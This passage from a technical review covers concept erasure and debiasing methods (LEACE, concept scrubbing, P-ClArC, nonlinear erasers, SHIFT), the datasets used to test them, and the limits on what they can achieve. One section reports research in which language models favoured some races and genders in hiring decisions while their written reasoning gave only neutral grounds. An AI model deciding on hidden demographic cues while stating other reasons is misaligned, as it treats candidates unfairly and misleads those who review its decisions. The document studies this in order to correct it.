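Refitting the last layer after LEACE makes no difference if the layer is trained by least squares, without a weight penalty, on the same data as LEACE. Let s_W be the layer's score for a profession and s_Z the least-squares prediction of gender, both centred and computed from the original representation. LEACE moves each point along δ by an amount proportional to s_Z, so the old layer's score becomes s_W − k·s_Z, where k makes its covariance with gender zero. Refitting finds the best least-squares prediction of the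 profession among linear scores that have zero covariance with gender. These are the linear scores that have zero covariance with s_Z, because the error Z − s_Z is uncorrelated with every entry of x. The best of them is s_W minus the part that can be predicted linearly from s_Z, which is also s_W − k·s_Z.

The change on BERT's biographies therefore probably comes from something specific to logistic regression, whose loss depends mostly on borderline cases. Suppose half the men and half the women in a dataset work in hospitals and the rest in offices. Suppose also that one entry of the representation is 1 for women and −1 for men among hospital staff, and the reverse among office staff. Its average is zero for both genders, so LEACE doesn't change it. Other entries separate hospitals from offices, so only hospital staff are borderline between "nurse" and "surgeon", and among them this entry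 reveals gender. The original classifier had a more direct gender signal, so it relied less on this one. A refitted classifier can give this entry more weight, which can restore female nurses' advantage over male nurses.

This explanation fits the numbers, but the experiment doesn't test it. The refitted classifier may instead have overcorrected, as the surgeon classifier did in the earlier worked example. The RMS gap can't rule this out because it doesn't show which gender has the advantage.

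Refitting sometimes restores less of the gap. Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, trained new linear classifiers on BERT representations of biographies edited with LEACE. Averaged over three runs, the RMS gap fell from 0.196 to 0.130 and accuracy from 80.1% to 79.4%, although the two papers' set-ups differ, which limits any comparison between them.

Testing both options takes little compute, and keeping the original layer is the better starting point for reducing the gap. If a new layer is unavoidable, weighting its training examples so that gender and profession are no longer correlated makes gender cues much less useful to the classifier during training. As the previous section showed, the choice between LEACE and SPLINCE does not matter if the new layer is trained without a weight penalty.

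### Why the layer matters

If a linear last layer directly follows the edit, linear guardedness gives men and women the same average score for every class. This guarantee doesn't extend to the probabilities, because the network computes them from the scores with the softmax function, which is not linear. *LEACE* notes that when there are more than two classes, another classifier that takes these probabilities as input can recover the erased attribute.

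After an edit at an earlier layer, the rest of the network can make the attribute linearly readable again. Suppose one entry of the edited representation is 0 for every woman, 1 for half the men and −1 for the other half. The entry's mean is zero for both genders, so no linear predictor of gender from this entry beats a constant guess. But most networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero. If the next layer applies one ReLU to the entry and another to its negative, the two outputs add up to 1 for every man and 0 for every woman, so a linear layer can now identify everyone's gender.

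An earlier edit may still be worthwhile, because it acts before the network has combined the attribute with other evidence. The layer where a probe reads the attribute best is not necessarily the right one to edit. In another experiment, the LEACE paper removed part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how well BERT filled in missing words. Performance changed only mildly up to layer 8 and dropped most at layer 11, even though linear probes detect part of speech best in earlier layers. With INLP, the largest effect came at layer 6, but INLP had removed hundreds of dimensions, so that drop may reflect general damage.

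### Editing every layer

Concept scrubbing applies LEACE throughout a network, so that each layer receives a linearly guarded input. The procedure works from the first layer to the last:

1. Compute the first layer's representations, fit LEACE to them and apply the edit.
2. Feed the edited representations into the next layer.
3. Fit a new LEACE map to that layer's representations, apply it, and continue to the end of the network.

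The order matters because each edit changes the representations in all later layers. Maps fitted to the unedited network may therefore fail to remove the attribute when they are all applied together. The researchers fitted the maps on about four million tokens (words or parts of words), and storing the representations took up to 500 GB. Recomputing the representations avoids this storage, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

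Scrubbing can do a lot of damage, even with LEACE's small edits. Removing part of speech at every layer of the language model Pythia 6.9B raised its prediction loss from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte, while removing random directions raised it only to 0.66. The scrubbed model did worse than a predictor that uses only word frequencies, which has a loss of 2.66. The researchers interpret the increase as evidence that language models rely heavily on part of speech, and they call for tests on much narrower concepts. Their interpretation is plausible, but a loss higher than the word-frequency predictor's suggests that the later layers also could not process the altered inputs properly.

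### Hiring decisions by language models

Race and gender are narrower concepts, and hiring decisions are a direct test of whether a model uses them. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks asked language models whether to interview job candidates. They used 111 real IT résumés and changed only the names, to signal a different race or gender. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, and they averaged the results over the four.

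The biases of up to 12% mentioned earlier are differences in interview rates. They appeared when the researchers added a company's name, location and culture, taken from the careers pages of firms such as Meta and General Motors, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In all the models, the differences favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The bias was not visible in the models' written reasoning, which contained only neutral grounds for the decisions.

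Karvonen and Marks edited every layer of several open models from the Gemma and Mistral families, without any retraining. For each layer, they took the difference between the mean representations of two demographic groups. They divided each entry by its standard deviation and scaled the result to a vector u of length one. They then moved every representation to the midpoint between the groups along u:

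x′ = x − (u·x − b)u,

where b is the average of the two groups' mean positions along u. Setting the position to zero instead damaged some models, and Gemma-3 could no longer give valid answers. Zero can be far from any value that the later layers normally receive, whereas the midpoint lies between two typical ones.

The edit reduced the difference in interview rates to below 2.5% in every setting, and usually below 1%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B and by 1–3.7% for the Gemma-3 models. In settings that had shown no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%.

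These results are strong evidence that the edit generalises, because the directions came from short synthetic scenarios rather than résumés. The edit also worked when no name revealed the candidate's race. The researchers added membership of an alumni network to anonymous résumés, from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one of similar standing (Georgetown or Emory). This also produced a bias, which the edit reduced. A college can signal things other than race, but the reduction suggests that the models were inferring race from the college.

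Comparing otherwise identical résumés tests only whether the name changes the decision. Comparing error rates would require labels for who is qualified.

### Suppressing a cue in image models

Image researchers use a very similar edit to suppress spurious cues. Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), which Anders, Weber and colleagues introduced in 2022, moves each representation to a neutral position along a concept activation vector u:

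x′ = x − [u·(x − m)]u,

where m is the mean representation of images without the cue. If the cue is a plaster on the skin, the edited representation has the average value for plaster-free images. The rest of the network stays as it was, so the method needs no training beyond estimating u and m.

A drawback of P-ClArC is that it also edits the activations of images that don't contain the cue. Among images without plasters, variation along u may reflect something useful, such as the colour of the lesion, and the edit removes it. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) therefore apply the edit only under certain conditions, such as when the network predicts a particular class or when an explanation method indicates that it relied on the cue. They tested this on ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs, and on computer-generated birds. The conditional edit harmed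 accuracy less while keeping reliance on the cue low. However, if the condition fails to trigger the edit for an image that needs it, the bias remains for that image.

P-ClArC requires someone to know the cue and label examples of it. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for cues using only ordinary class labels. They work with the output of the final ReLU layer, just before the classifier, and proceed in four steps:

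1. Cut the images that the network assigns to a class into patches, and decompose the patches' representations into about ten non-negative concept vectors.
2. For each misclassified image, shift the representation a step in the direction that would correct the prediction.
3. Give a high score to concepts that this step adds to images the class had missed and removes from images wrongly assigned to the class.
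4. At test time, subtract the high-scoring concepts from every image's representation, restore the original length of the vector and pass it to the unchanged classifier.

The reasoning is that a waterbird on land already has the features of a waterbird, so if the network misclassifies it, the missing evidence is more likely to be water.

| | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
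| Original network | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| After removing high-scoring concepts | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| After removing as many random concepts | 43.7% | 45.4% |

The result on Waterbirds is convincing. Overall accuracy also rose, from 82.1% to 86.4%, and the concepts mostly showed backgrounds such as bamboo or waves. The result on CelebA is less clear. The standard error for random removal was 17.9 percentage points, so the control can't rule out that removing other concepts would have worked equally well. The concepts found there reflected hair shape and length, which are only partly related to the gender label. Vitry and colleagues point out that their method also needs enough misclassified images to learn from.

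### Training the network not to use the cue

If retraining is possible, one can make the network less sensitive to the bias direction instead of editing its representations at test time. Dreyer and colleagues do this with a method called RR-ClArC, which adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

(∇f(x)·u)²,

where f(x) is the network's output as a function of the representation x at the chosen layer. The gradient ∇f(x) measures how much each entry affects the output, so the penalty is large if a small move along u would change the prediction.

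If only a linear last layer follows, the gradient is that layer's weight vector w. The penalty is then (w·u)², and reducing it to zero stops the layer from using u. At an earlier layer, the gradient differs from image to image, and a small gradient at the training images does not rule out an effect from a larger change along u. In both cases, the penalty leaves the bias information in the representation. Dreyer and colleagues report that the method reduced biases in ISIC photographs, hand X-rays from the Bone Age dataset and CelebA portraits.

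Adversarial training is meant to remove the information itself. In *Deep Concept Removal*, Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) place linear probes at several layers at once. They train the probes on a separate set of images with and without the concept, so the main training data need no attribute labels. The encoder is trained to shrink the probes' weights rather than increase their loss, on the idea that large weights mean the layer contains a lot of information about the concept. Klochkov and colleagues call this penalty a heuristic. They also normalise the layers' outputs, because otherwise the network could change the size of the weights just by rescaling its representations.

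Klochkov and colleagues studied the choice of layers with images of handwritten digits on a striped background, where the angle of the stripes revealed the digit. The test images had no stripes. With a probe only at the last hidden layer, two small networks reached up to 98% accuracy, but a third, whose middle layers were much wider than its last hidden layer, reached only 84%. Adding a probe at the widest layer raised the third network's accuracy to about 98%. They suggest that squeezing a wide layer into a narrow one entangles the concept with useful features, and recommend placing probes at most of the layers just before such a narrowing.

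The results on photographs were mixed. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 83.9%, compared with 79.7% for ordinary training, but on Waterbirds it was 68.2%, compared with 85.5%. Klochkov and colleagues took both baseline figures from another study, so some of the difference may come from the set-up. They suspect that simple visual features such as backgrounds are harder to remove than higher-level ones. The method also slows training and does not scale well to larger networks, so it is hard to recommend for a background cue.

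### Why nonlinear classifiers can still recover the attribute

Applying linear erasure to many nonlinear functions of the representation stops classifiers that are linear in those functions, but a classifier that is nonlinear in them can still predict the attribute, as Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

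Newer methods therefore aim to make the representation statistically independent of the attribute. They measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which extends the covariance between representation and attribute to a large family of smooth functions of both. With a suitable family, the population value of HSIC is zero only if the two are independent, in which case no classifier can predict the attribute from the representation better than by guessing. A finite sample gives only an estimate of that value.

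### Three nonlinear erasers

KINDER is the closest of the new methods to linear erasure. It replaces the representation with several hundred random cosine functions of its entries, then projects out the differences between the attribute groups' averages. Higher-order versions also remove differences in covariances and higher moments. The general guarantee covers only the statistics the user chooses to equalise. Mogharabin and colleagues prove full independence only under stronger assumptions, such as that these statistics are rich enough to identify each group's distribution. On a dataset of tweets, the basic version lowered HSIC by only 2.5%. The third-order version lowered it by 57%, which still left considerable dependence.

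Obliviator trains a neural network to produce a new representation that has low HSIC with the attribute and high HSIC with the original representation. If task labels are available, it can also keep the new representation's HSIC with those high. Because these goals conflict, Akbari and colleagues work towards them gradually, over several rounds of training. After each round, they look for functions of the new representation that carry useful information but have no covariance with the attribute. The next round starts from those functions.

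*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. The encoder turns x into a code h of 512 numbers, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct x from h and the person's gender. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between h and gender. Because the decoder receives gender as a separate input, h doesn't have to contain it.

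If h is fully independent of the attribute Z, the information it contains about x is

I(x; h) = H(x | Z) − H(x | h, Z),

where H(x | Z) is the uncertainty about x that remains once Z is known. The data determine the first term. Perfect reconstruction makes the second term zero, so h then retains as much information as any attribute-independent code computed from x can. This shows that a perfect solution would be ideal, but not that training finds one.

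The full guarantee also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute. Biographies violate this assumption because profession and gender are correlated. Simai and colleagues simulated such violations by making one useful feature depend more and more strongly on the attribute. A neural probe for the attribute stayed at chance throughout, but the feature became harder to recover from the code. Features unrelated to the attribute could still be recovered.

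### What nonlinear erasure achieves and costs

Always guessing "man" is right for 53.7% of the biographies. Simai and colleagues compared their method with Obliviator at the point where a five-layer neural probe predicted gender with about 56% accuracy.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | 25 minutes |
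| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | 17 minutes |
| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | 9 minutes |

The times are for the longest runs on an H200, a high-end graphics processor. Profession accuracy was about 80.5% without erasure, so the autoencoder lowered it by six or seven percentage points. Other kinds of probe, including a nearest-neighbour classifier, predicted gender with 54.3–56.8% accuracy, so the result did not depend on one weak probe. The comparison uses the best of five training runs for each method, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would in a typical run.

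Some dependence remained even so. In one of Simai and colleagues' experiments on tweets, a statistical test detected dependence between code and race in none of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets, but in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000.

Simai and colleagues don't report the TPR gap after erasure on the biographies, but Mogharabin and colleagues do for KINDER. Over three runs, KINDER lowered the RMS gap from 0.196 to 0.143, while LEACE lowered it to 0.130. KINDER's accuracy was 82.1%, higher than with LEACE and higher than the 80.1% of the unedited representation. Its cosine functions let a linear classifier learn curved boundaries, so the gain in accuracy may have little to do with removing gender. Applying the same functions without erasure would test this. On a dataset of hospital records, fitting KINDER took 3–9 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for LEACE and 172 for INLP.

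All three methods change the form of the representation, so the old last layer no longer fits. Mogharabin and colleagues warn that replacing it can hurt performance. When they predicted deaths in intensive care, KINDER reached 92.1% accuracy if they trained it together with the encoder and the network's usual output layers, and 79.8% if they trained a linear classifier separately. The drop in accuracy exaggerates the difference, because only about 10% of the patients died. A model that never predicts death is right about 90% of the time, and one that finds more deaths can have lower accuracy. The F1 score, which balances missed deaths against false alarms, was 46.2 with the usual output layers and 44.5 with the linear classifier, compared with 41.7 without erasure.

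The autoencoder makes it possible to keep the old classifier, because its decoder produces representations in the original form. Simai and colleagues converted women's biographies by labelling the author as a man in the decoder's input, then passed the results to a neural profession classifier trained on unedited representations. Accuracy was 78.2% and the RMS gap was 0.105. Simply shifting the women's representations by the difference between the group means gave the same accuracy, to one decimal place, and a gap of 0.109.

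The extra work of nonlinear erasure is therefore easiest to justify when others will receive the representations and may train any classifier on them. For a profession classifier with a linear last layer, LEACE is simpler and produced the smaller gap in the one direct comparison of TPR gaps.

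## Choosing or building a dataset to test on

Testing any of these methods requires examples with both a task label and an attribute label. Many of the experiments described so far reuse the same six datasets, which differ in where the attribute labels come from and how the correlation between the two labels arose.

| Dataset | Task label | Attribute and source of its labels | Correlation | Rarest training group |
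|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | 28 occupations | Gender, from pronouns | Found: for example, 14.6% of surgeons are women | Under 1,000 biographies in 7 occupations |
| Twitter dialect | Sentiment, from emojis | Race, inferred from dialect and location | Usually set by resampling | Set by the experimenter |
| Twitter gender | Whether a tweet mentions another user | Gender, supplied with the data | Usually set by resampling | Set by the experimenter |
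| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender, judged from the photograph | Found: 24% of women and 2% of men are blond | 1,387 blond men out of 162,770 images |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background, chosen by the researchers | Constructed: 95% of birds match their background | 56 waterbirds on land out of 4,795 images |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Negation words, found by a word search | Found: 76% of pairs with negation are contradictions, 30% of the rest | 1,521 entailments with negation out of 206,175 pairs |

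The figures for CelebA, Waterbirds and MultiNLI describe the training sets that Sagawa and colleagues prepared. Other studies use the same names for different tests. For instance, the MultiNLI results for JSE concern exclamation marks that the researchers added, not negation words.

Bias in Bios is the most useful of the six for fairness, because its gender imbalances are real and it lets you measure a separate gender gap for each occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched a web archive for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. The job title became the label, and the classifier sees only the text after that first sentence. They collected 397,340 biographies, including 118,400 of professors, the most common occupation, and 1,406 of rappers, the least common. People with online biographies in English differ from the overall workforce, so the gaps don't carry over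 directly to job applicants.

Waterbirds is better suited to testing whether a method removes a spurious cue. The researchers chose every background, so the attribute labels contain no errors.

### Found and constructed correlations

A correlation that already exists in a dataset makes a test more like actual use, but its strength is fixed. To see how a method's side effects grow as the correlation gets stronger, researchers create their own correlations, either by adding a cue to the data or by sampling from a larger dataset in chosen proportions.

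To test SPLINCE, Holsteg and colleagues drew 75,000 training biographies, half of them of professors. They varied the share of professors who were men and the share of people in other occupations who were women, keeping the two equal. When both shares were 90%, the training set had 3,750 female professors and 3,750 men in other occupations. The test set had 25,000 biographies, 6,250 for each combination of gender and occupation, so the two were uncorrelated.

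At 90%, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of the covariance between representation and task label, and SAL kept 0.1%. SPLINCE keeps all of it by design. But on the full dataset with 28 occupations, a retrained last layer was 81.5–81.6% accurate after any of the three methods. The TPR gap was 12.9–13.3 percentage points, compared with 14.2 without removal. Holsteg and colleagues suggest that gender is less strongly related to the 28 occupations than to the label in the constructed set. Because a difference between methods can be large at a constructed correlation and disappear at the natural one, it is worth testing both.

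In *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) made eleven training sets from photographs of cats and dogs with dark or light fur, after setting aside 20% of each combination for testing. Across the sets, the share of dogs that had dark fur, and of cats that had light fur, rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. An ordinary network was 85.9% accurate when the share was 50%, 80.0% at 10% and 77.3% at 90%. The 50% set is a useful control because fur colour and species are uncorrelated in it, so any accuracy lost there when a debiasing method is applied must come from the method. All the sets had to be the same size, so the rarest combination limited each to fewer than 2,500 images.

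An uncorrelated test set is appropriate if the correlation will also be absent in use. Reimers and colleagues give the example of a driver assistance system that estimates the risk of aquaplaning. Because driving on flooded roads is dangerous, engineers photograph aquaplaning at a special facility, so the background correlates with the label in the training images but not on the road. Their other example is a system that predicts absence from work and ought to ignore pregnancy. Sex also affects absence in the workplace where the system would be used, so accuracy on an uncorrelated test set would not predict accuracy there.

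### Attribute labels that are guesses

Attribute labels in datasets about people are often inferred. Inferring gender from the pronouns in a biography leaves out people whom neither "he" nor "she" fits, and someone other than the subject may have written the biography. Inferring race from dialect mislabels people who don't write in the dialect expected of their race.

Random errors do little harm to the estimated direction. Suppose the two attribute groups are the same size and a share e of the labels in each is wrong, regardless of the representation. Each labelled group then contains a share e of the other one, so the difference between their means is

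(1 − 2e)δ.

This vector is shorter than δ but points the same way, so the projection doesn't change. Errors that depend on the text are more serious. If the software that infers race relies on words that also express sentiment, the estimated direction will also contain sentiment.

Random errors in group labels distort measured gaps, especially for rare groups. In *Bias in Bios*, the gap for surgeons is 16.5 points. If 5% of the gender labels were wrong, about 24% of the surgeons labelled as women would be men, because male surgeons far outnumber female ones. The measured gap for the same classifier would then be only 12.5 points.

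### Small and overlapping groups

The test set contains a quarter of the biographies, including about 350 rappers. If one in ten of them were a woman, the true positive rate for female rappers would be estimated from 35 people. If that rate were really 70%, the estimate would have a standard error of 7.7 percentage points. Averaging over occupations does not remove this noise from the RMS gap, because squaring makes every random difference positive. Even a perfectly fair classifier will therefore usually have an RMS gap above zero on a finite test set.

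Researchers can drop the sparse classes, but the test then measures bias only in the classes that remain. To build a balanced sample, De-Arteaga and colleagues kept only the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 training biographies for each gender. The seven occupations they dropped include some of the most imbalanced, where bias may be worst.

The number of groups also multiplies when a dataset has several attributes. CivilComments-WILDS, a dataset of online comments, labels each comment as toxic or not and records which of eight identities it mentions, such as "Muslim" or "female". Splitting it by every combination of label and identities would produce 512 groups, many of them presumably almost empty. Its standard test instead uses 16 overlapping groups, such as toxic comments that mention Muslims. A comment that mentions two identities counts in two groups, so a classifier can score well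 on each identity and still fail on particular combinations.

In CelebA, gender is correlated with makeup, lipstick and hair colour, so the mean difference between men and women partly reflects these attributes too. A test that uses only the gender labels cannot measure how much information about them the projection removed. Since CelebA labels 40 attributes, one can train probes for the other attributes before and after the edit and compare their accuracy.

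### Biased labels and uncertain features

The task label may itself be biased. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines COMPAS, a dataset of convicted offenders widely used in fairness research. The task label in that analysis is the risk of reoffending that a commercial program assigned to each person. COMPAS is known for its bias against African Americans, so a classifier that predicted these labels perfectly would reproduce that bias.

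Even with reliable labels, it is often unclear which features belong to the attribute. Kumar and colleagues count a feature as part of the attribute if changing the attribute in the input would change the feature, but for most attributes nobody knows exactly how the input should change. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish between what a classifier would predict if a biography used the other gender's pronouns and what it would predict if the person had been of the other gender. One can find the first prediction by swapping the pronouns. Finding the second would also require changing everything else that depends on gender, possibly including the person's specialism and how they describe their work.

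Constructed cues avoid this problem. A researcher can paste the same bird onto a different background and see which features change. Such data can show whether a method removed the right features, but not whether it would work for gender, which has no boundary as clear as the one between a bird and its background.

### How strong and how common the bias is

Kuang and colleagues argue that most benchmarks misrepresent how bias occurs in practice. They describe a dataset by two quantities. The magnitude of bias measures how much an attribute value z changes the distribution of the task label:

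ρ(z) = KL(P(W), P(W | Z = z)) = Σ P(w) log[P(w) / P(w | z)], summed over all labels w.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The prevalence of bias is the share of examples whose attribute value has a magnitude above some threshold θ:

prevalence = Σ P(Z = z), summed over all z with ρ(z) > θ.

Suppose 8% of a collection's photographs contain a skateboard and 90% of those show a man, while half of all the photographs show a man. The magnitude for "skateboard" is 0.51. Among the photographs without a skateboard, 46.5% show a man, so the magnitude for "no skateboard" is 0.002. Only the skateboard photographs exceed a threshold of 0.1, so the prevalence is 0.08. The other 92% are neither majority nor minority examples in any useful sense, and Kuang and colleagues call them bias-neutral.

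With a threshold of 0.1, they found a prevalence of 1 in existing benchmarks, compared with 0.08 for men and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of internet photographs, and 0.15 for race and risk level in COMPAS. They also proved that, when a label and an attribute have two values each, both attribute values can be strongly biased only if the label and the attribute are about equally common and each is split fairly evenly. This is because the overall label distribution is an average over the attribute values. A rare cue can shift the label distribution a long way, but its absence then shifts it only slightly in the other direction.

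Benchmarks and real data differ less sharply than these figures suggest. The group sizes from Sagawa and colleagues give these results for three of the standard datasets.

| Dataset | Magnitude for each attribute value | Prevalence at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water 0.96, land 0.43 | 1 |
| CelebA, hair colour | Men 0.18, women 0.03 | 0.42 |
| MultiNLI | Negation 0.41, no negation below 0.01 | 0.07 |

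MultiNLI is therefore about as close to the real-world pattern as COCO. The task matters too, since Kuang and colleagues found that CelebA looks like a typical benchmark when the task is to detect heavy makeup. The measure is unreliable for small samples because a single empty group makes the magnitude infinite.

### Why some debiasing methods fail when bias is rare

Kuang and colleagues tested methods that work without attribute labels. Learning from Failure (LfF), for example, trains two networks together. The first is meant to pick up the easy cue, while the second gives more weight to examples the first gets wrong. DisEnt also mixes features from different examples to break up the correlation. The table shows accuracy on balanced test images from Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds.

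| Bias in the training data | Ordinary training | LfF | DisEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and common | 53.4% | 64.6% | 67.4% |
| Strong but rare | 89.8% | 63.3% | 72.2% |
| Weak | 91.7% | 69.7% | 74.9% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 75.2% |

The methods helped only in the first row, which resembles the usual benchmarks. When bias is rare, most examples are neutral, and the first network learns to classify them from the digit. The second network therefore gives them little weight, although they are the best evidence about the task. Kuang and colleagues reduced the problem by shuffling image patches while training the first network, so that it could use the colour but not the digit. This raised LfF's accuracy with weak bias to 91.2%, which was still no better than ordinary training.

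Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, found a similar pattern. When 20% of the training images in Waterbirds broke the correlation, ordinary training reached 79.2% accuracy on an unbiased test set, while three methods that don't use attribute labels reached 72.9–78.0%. They also warn against choosing a method's settings by average accuracy on a random validation set, which consists mostly of majority examples, and recommend using the harmonic mean of the accuracies on majority and minority examples instead. If 5% of examples are in the minority, a classifier that is right for 98% of the majority and 40% of the minority has an average accuracy of 95.1%, but a harmonic mean of only 57%.

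None of these are projection methods. LEACE and similar projection methods use attribute labels, so they don't depend on a first network to find the cue and may not fail in the same way. Their tests should also include cases where the bias is mild or absent, because a method tested only at 95% agreement may do harm in those cases.

When a cue is rare, most of the inputs that a fixed projection edits don't contain it, which worsens the drawback of P-ClArC described earlier. δ can still contain task information when the cue is rare, because the amount depends on how much the label distribution differs between attribute values. In the skateboard example, 90% of photographs with a skateboard show a man, compared with 46.5% of those without one. If the task is to recognise men, δ will contain much of the difference between photographs of men and of women, even though skateboards are rare.

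### When the label and the attribute coincide

In the extreme case, every surgeon in the data is a man and every nurse is a woman. The task labels (profession) then match the attribute labels (gender) exactly, so a learning algorithm given only the representations and these labels cannot distinguish predicting profession from predicting gender.

Each linear method breaks down in its own way:

- LEACE removes the difference between men and women, which is also the difference between surgeons and nurses. No linear classifier can then predict either.
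- SPLINCE has no solution, because δ and τ are parallel.
- TC-LEACE has nothing to remove, because nobody in either profession differs in gender from the rest.
- JSE finds two perpendicular directions, but swapping their names leaves its total loss unchanged. The data cannot show which one is gender.

In two training sets of cats and dogs, fur colour identified the species perfectly. After training on either set, the ordinary network and all the debiasing methods that Reimers and colleagues compared were only 59.0–62.7% accurate on the unbiased test set.

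Another of their experiments seems to contradict this. Every cross in the training images was green and every square was violet, yet on test images where shape and colour were independent, their methods recognised shape with 84.0–85.4% accuracy, and colour with 86.7–87.1% when that was the task. This is partly because the researchers chose each method's settings on an unbiased validation set, which contained the information missing from the training images.

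The ordinary network's results confirm that the settings mattered. After training on the same kind of images, it reached 81.9% accuracy for shape and 79.1% for colour, which add up to 161%. If the test set is split evenly between the four combinations of shape and colour, a single classifier's two accuracies can add up to at most 150%, because its predictions can match both shape and colour in only half the images and must match exactly one in the rest. The networks must therefore have differed between the two tasks, and the training images cannot have caused the difference. The debiasing methods also received a numerical measure of the unwanted cue, such as the mean colour, which can vary among images of the same shape even when they all have the same yes-or-no label.

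### A limit from information theory

*Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* (2023) states the problem as an inequality. If the attribute determines the label, then

I(x; W) ≤ I(x; Z),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. A representation can therefore reveal no more about the label than about the attribute. A follow-up, *SABAF* (2023), extends this to weaker correlations:

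I(x; W) ≤ I(x; Z) + H(W | Z),

where H(W | Z) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known. The proof takes two steps. First, x reveals at least as much about W and Z together as about W alone, so I(x; W) ≤ I(x; Z) + I(x; W | Z). Second, x cannot reveal more about W, given Z, than there is left to know, so the last term is at most H(W | Z).

In the earlier worked example, where profession and gender agree in 90% of cases, H(W | Z) is 0.47 bits, while the profession carries 1 bit. A representation that contains no information about gender therefore keeps less than half the information about profession. At 99% agreement, it keeps at most 0.08 bits.

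The actual limit on accuracy is even stricter. A classifier that uses a representation independent of gender must predict "surgeon" equally often for men and women. At 90% agreement, 90% of the men and 10% of the women are surgeons. Whatever shared rate the classifier predicts, its error rates for men and women add up to at least 80 percentage points. With equal numbers of men and women, its accuracy is therefore at most 60%.

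The 2023 paper tested existing methods on CelebA and on Adult, a dataset for predicting income, with the attribute and label completely confounded. None of the methods could remove much information about the attribute. This result alone does not show that the classifiers used the attribute, because if every surgeon is a man, even the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender will reveal it. Testing whether a classifier uses gender requires examples that break the pattern, such as female surgeons.

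### Using human judgement in place of data

If the label and the attribute always occur together in the data, the information needed to separate them has to come from elsewhere. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) got it by examining what a network's features mean. They trained a linear classifier on representations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only the male professors and female nurses in *Bias in Bios*. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

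Their method, SHIFT, relies on sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite a representation as a sum of many directions, of which only a few are active for any input:

x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + error,

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its strength and b is a constant. The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were set to zero, and keep the features with the largest effects.
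2. Look at the texts that activate each of these features most and the words it makes more or less likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If desired, retrain the classifier on the same confounded data.

Marks and colleagues found 67 influential features and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women in women's biographies. Unlike a projection, setting a feature to zero changes nothing for inputs where that feature is inactive.

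In the table, "matches gender" is the share of predictions that would be right if "professor" meant "man" and "nurse" meant "woman". A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
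| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier classified about three quarters of the female professors and male nurses by gender rather than profession. After SHIFT and retraining, it performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data. Using human judgement to choose which features to remove also gave a better result for the worst-performing group than automatically removing the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Marks and colleagues gave up on judging individual neurons by hand because they were too hard to interpret.

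SHIFT is consistent with the argument that confounded data cannot separate gender from profession. Pythia had learned from a large body of other text, in which plenty of professors are women, so it could already represent gender and profession separately. People then decided which features to keep. The evidence is still narrow because it covers only one small model and one pair of professions. Marks and colleagues also judged the features themselves and knew that gender was the confound, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. Their autoencoders left 1–15% of the variance in the representations unexplained, and unwanted information could remain there.

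Later studies reused the experiment. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general autoencoders with specialised ones and raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining. Some of this gain may come from labels, because the paper used balanced labels to choose the features, while its figures for the general autoencoders match those Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) finds the influential features by training a sparse linear classifier on them. It reports accuracy similar to SHIFT's with fewer features and a much shorter running time.

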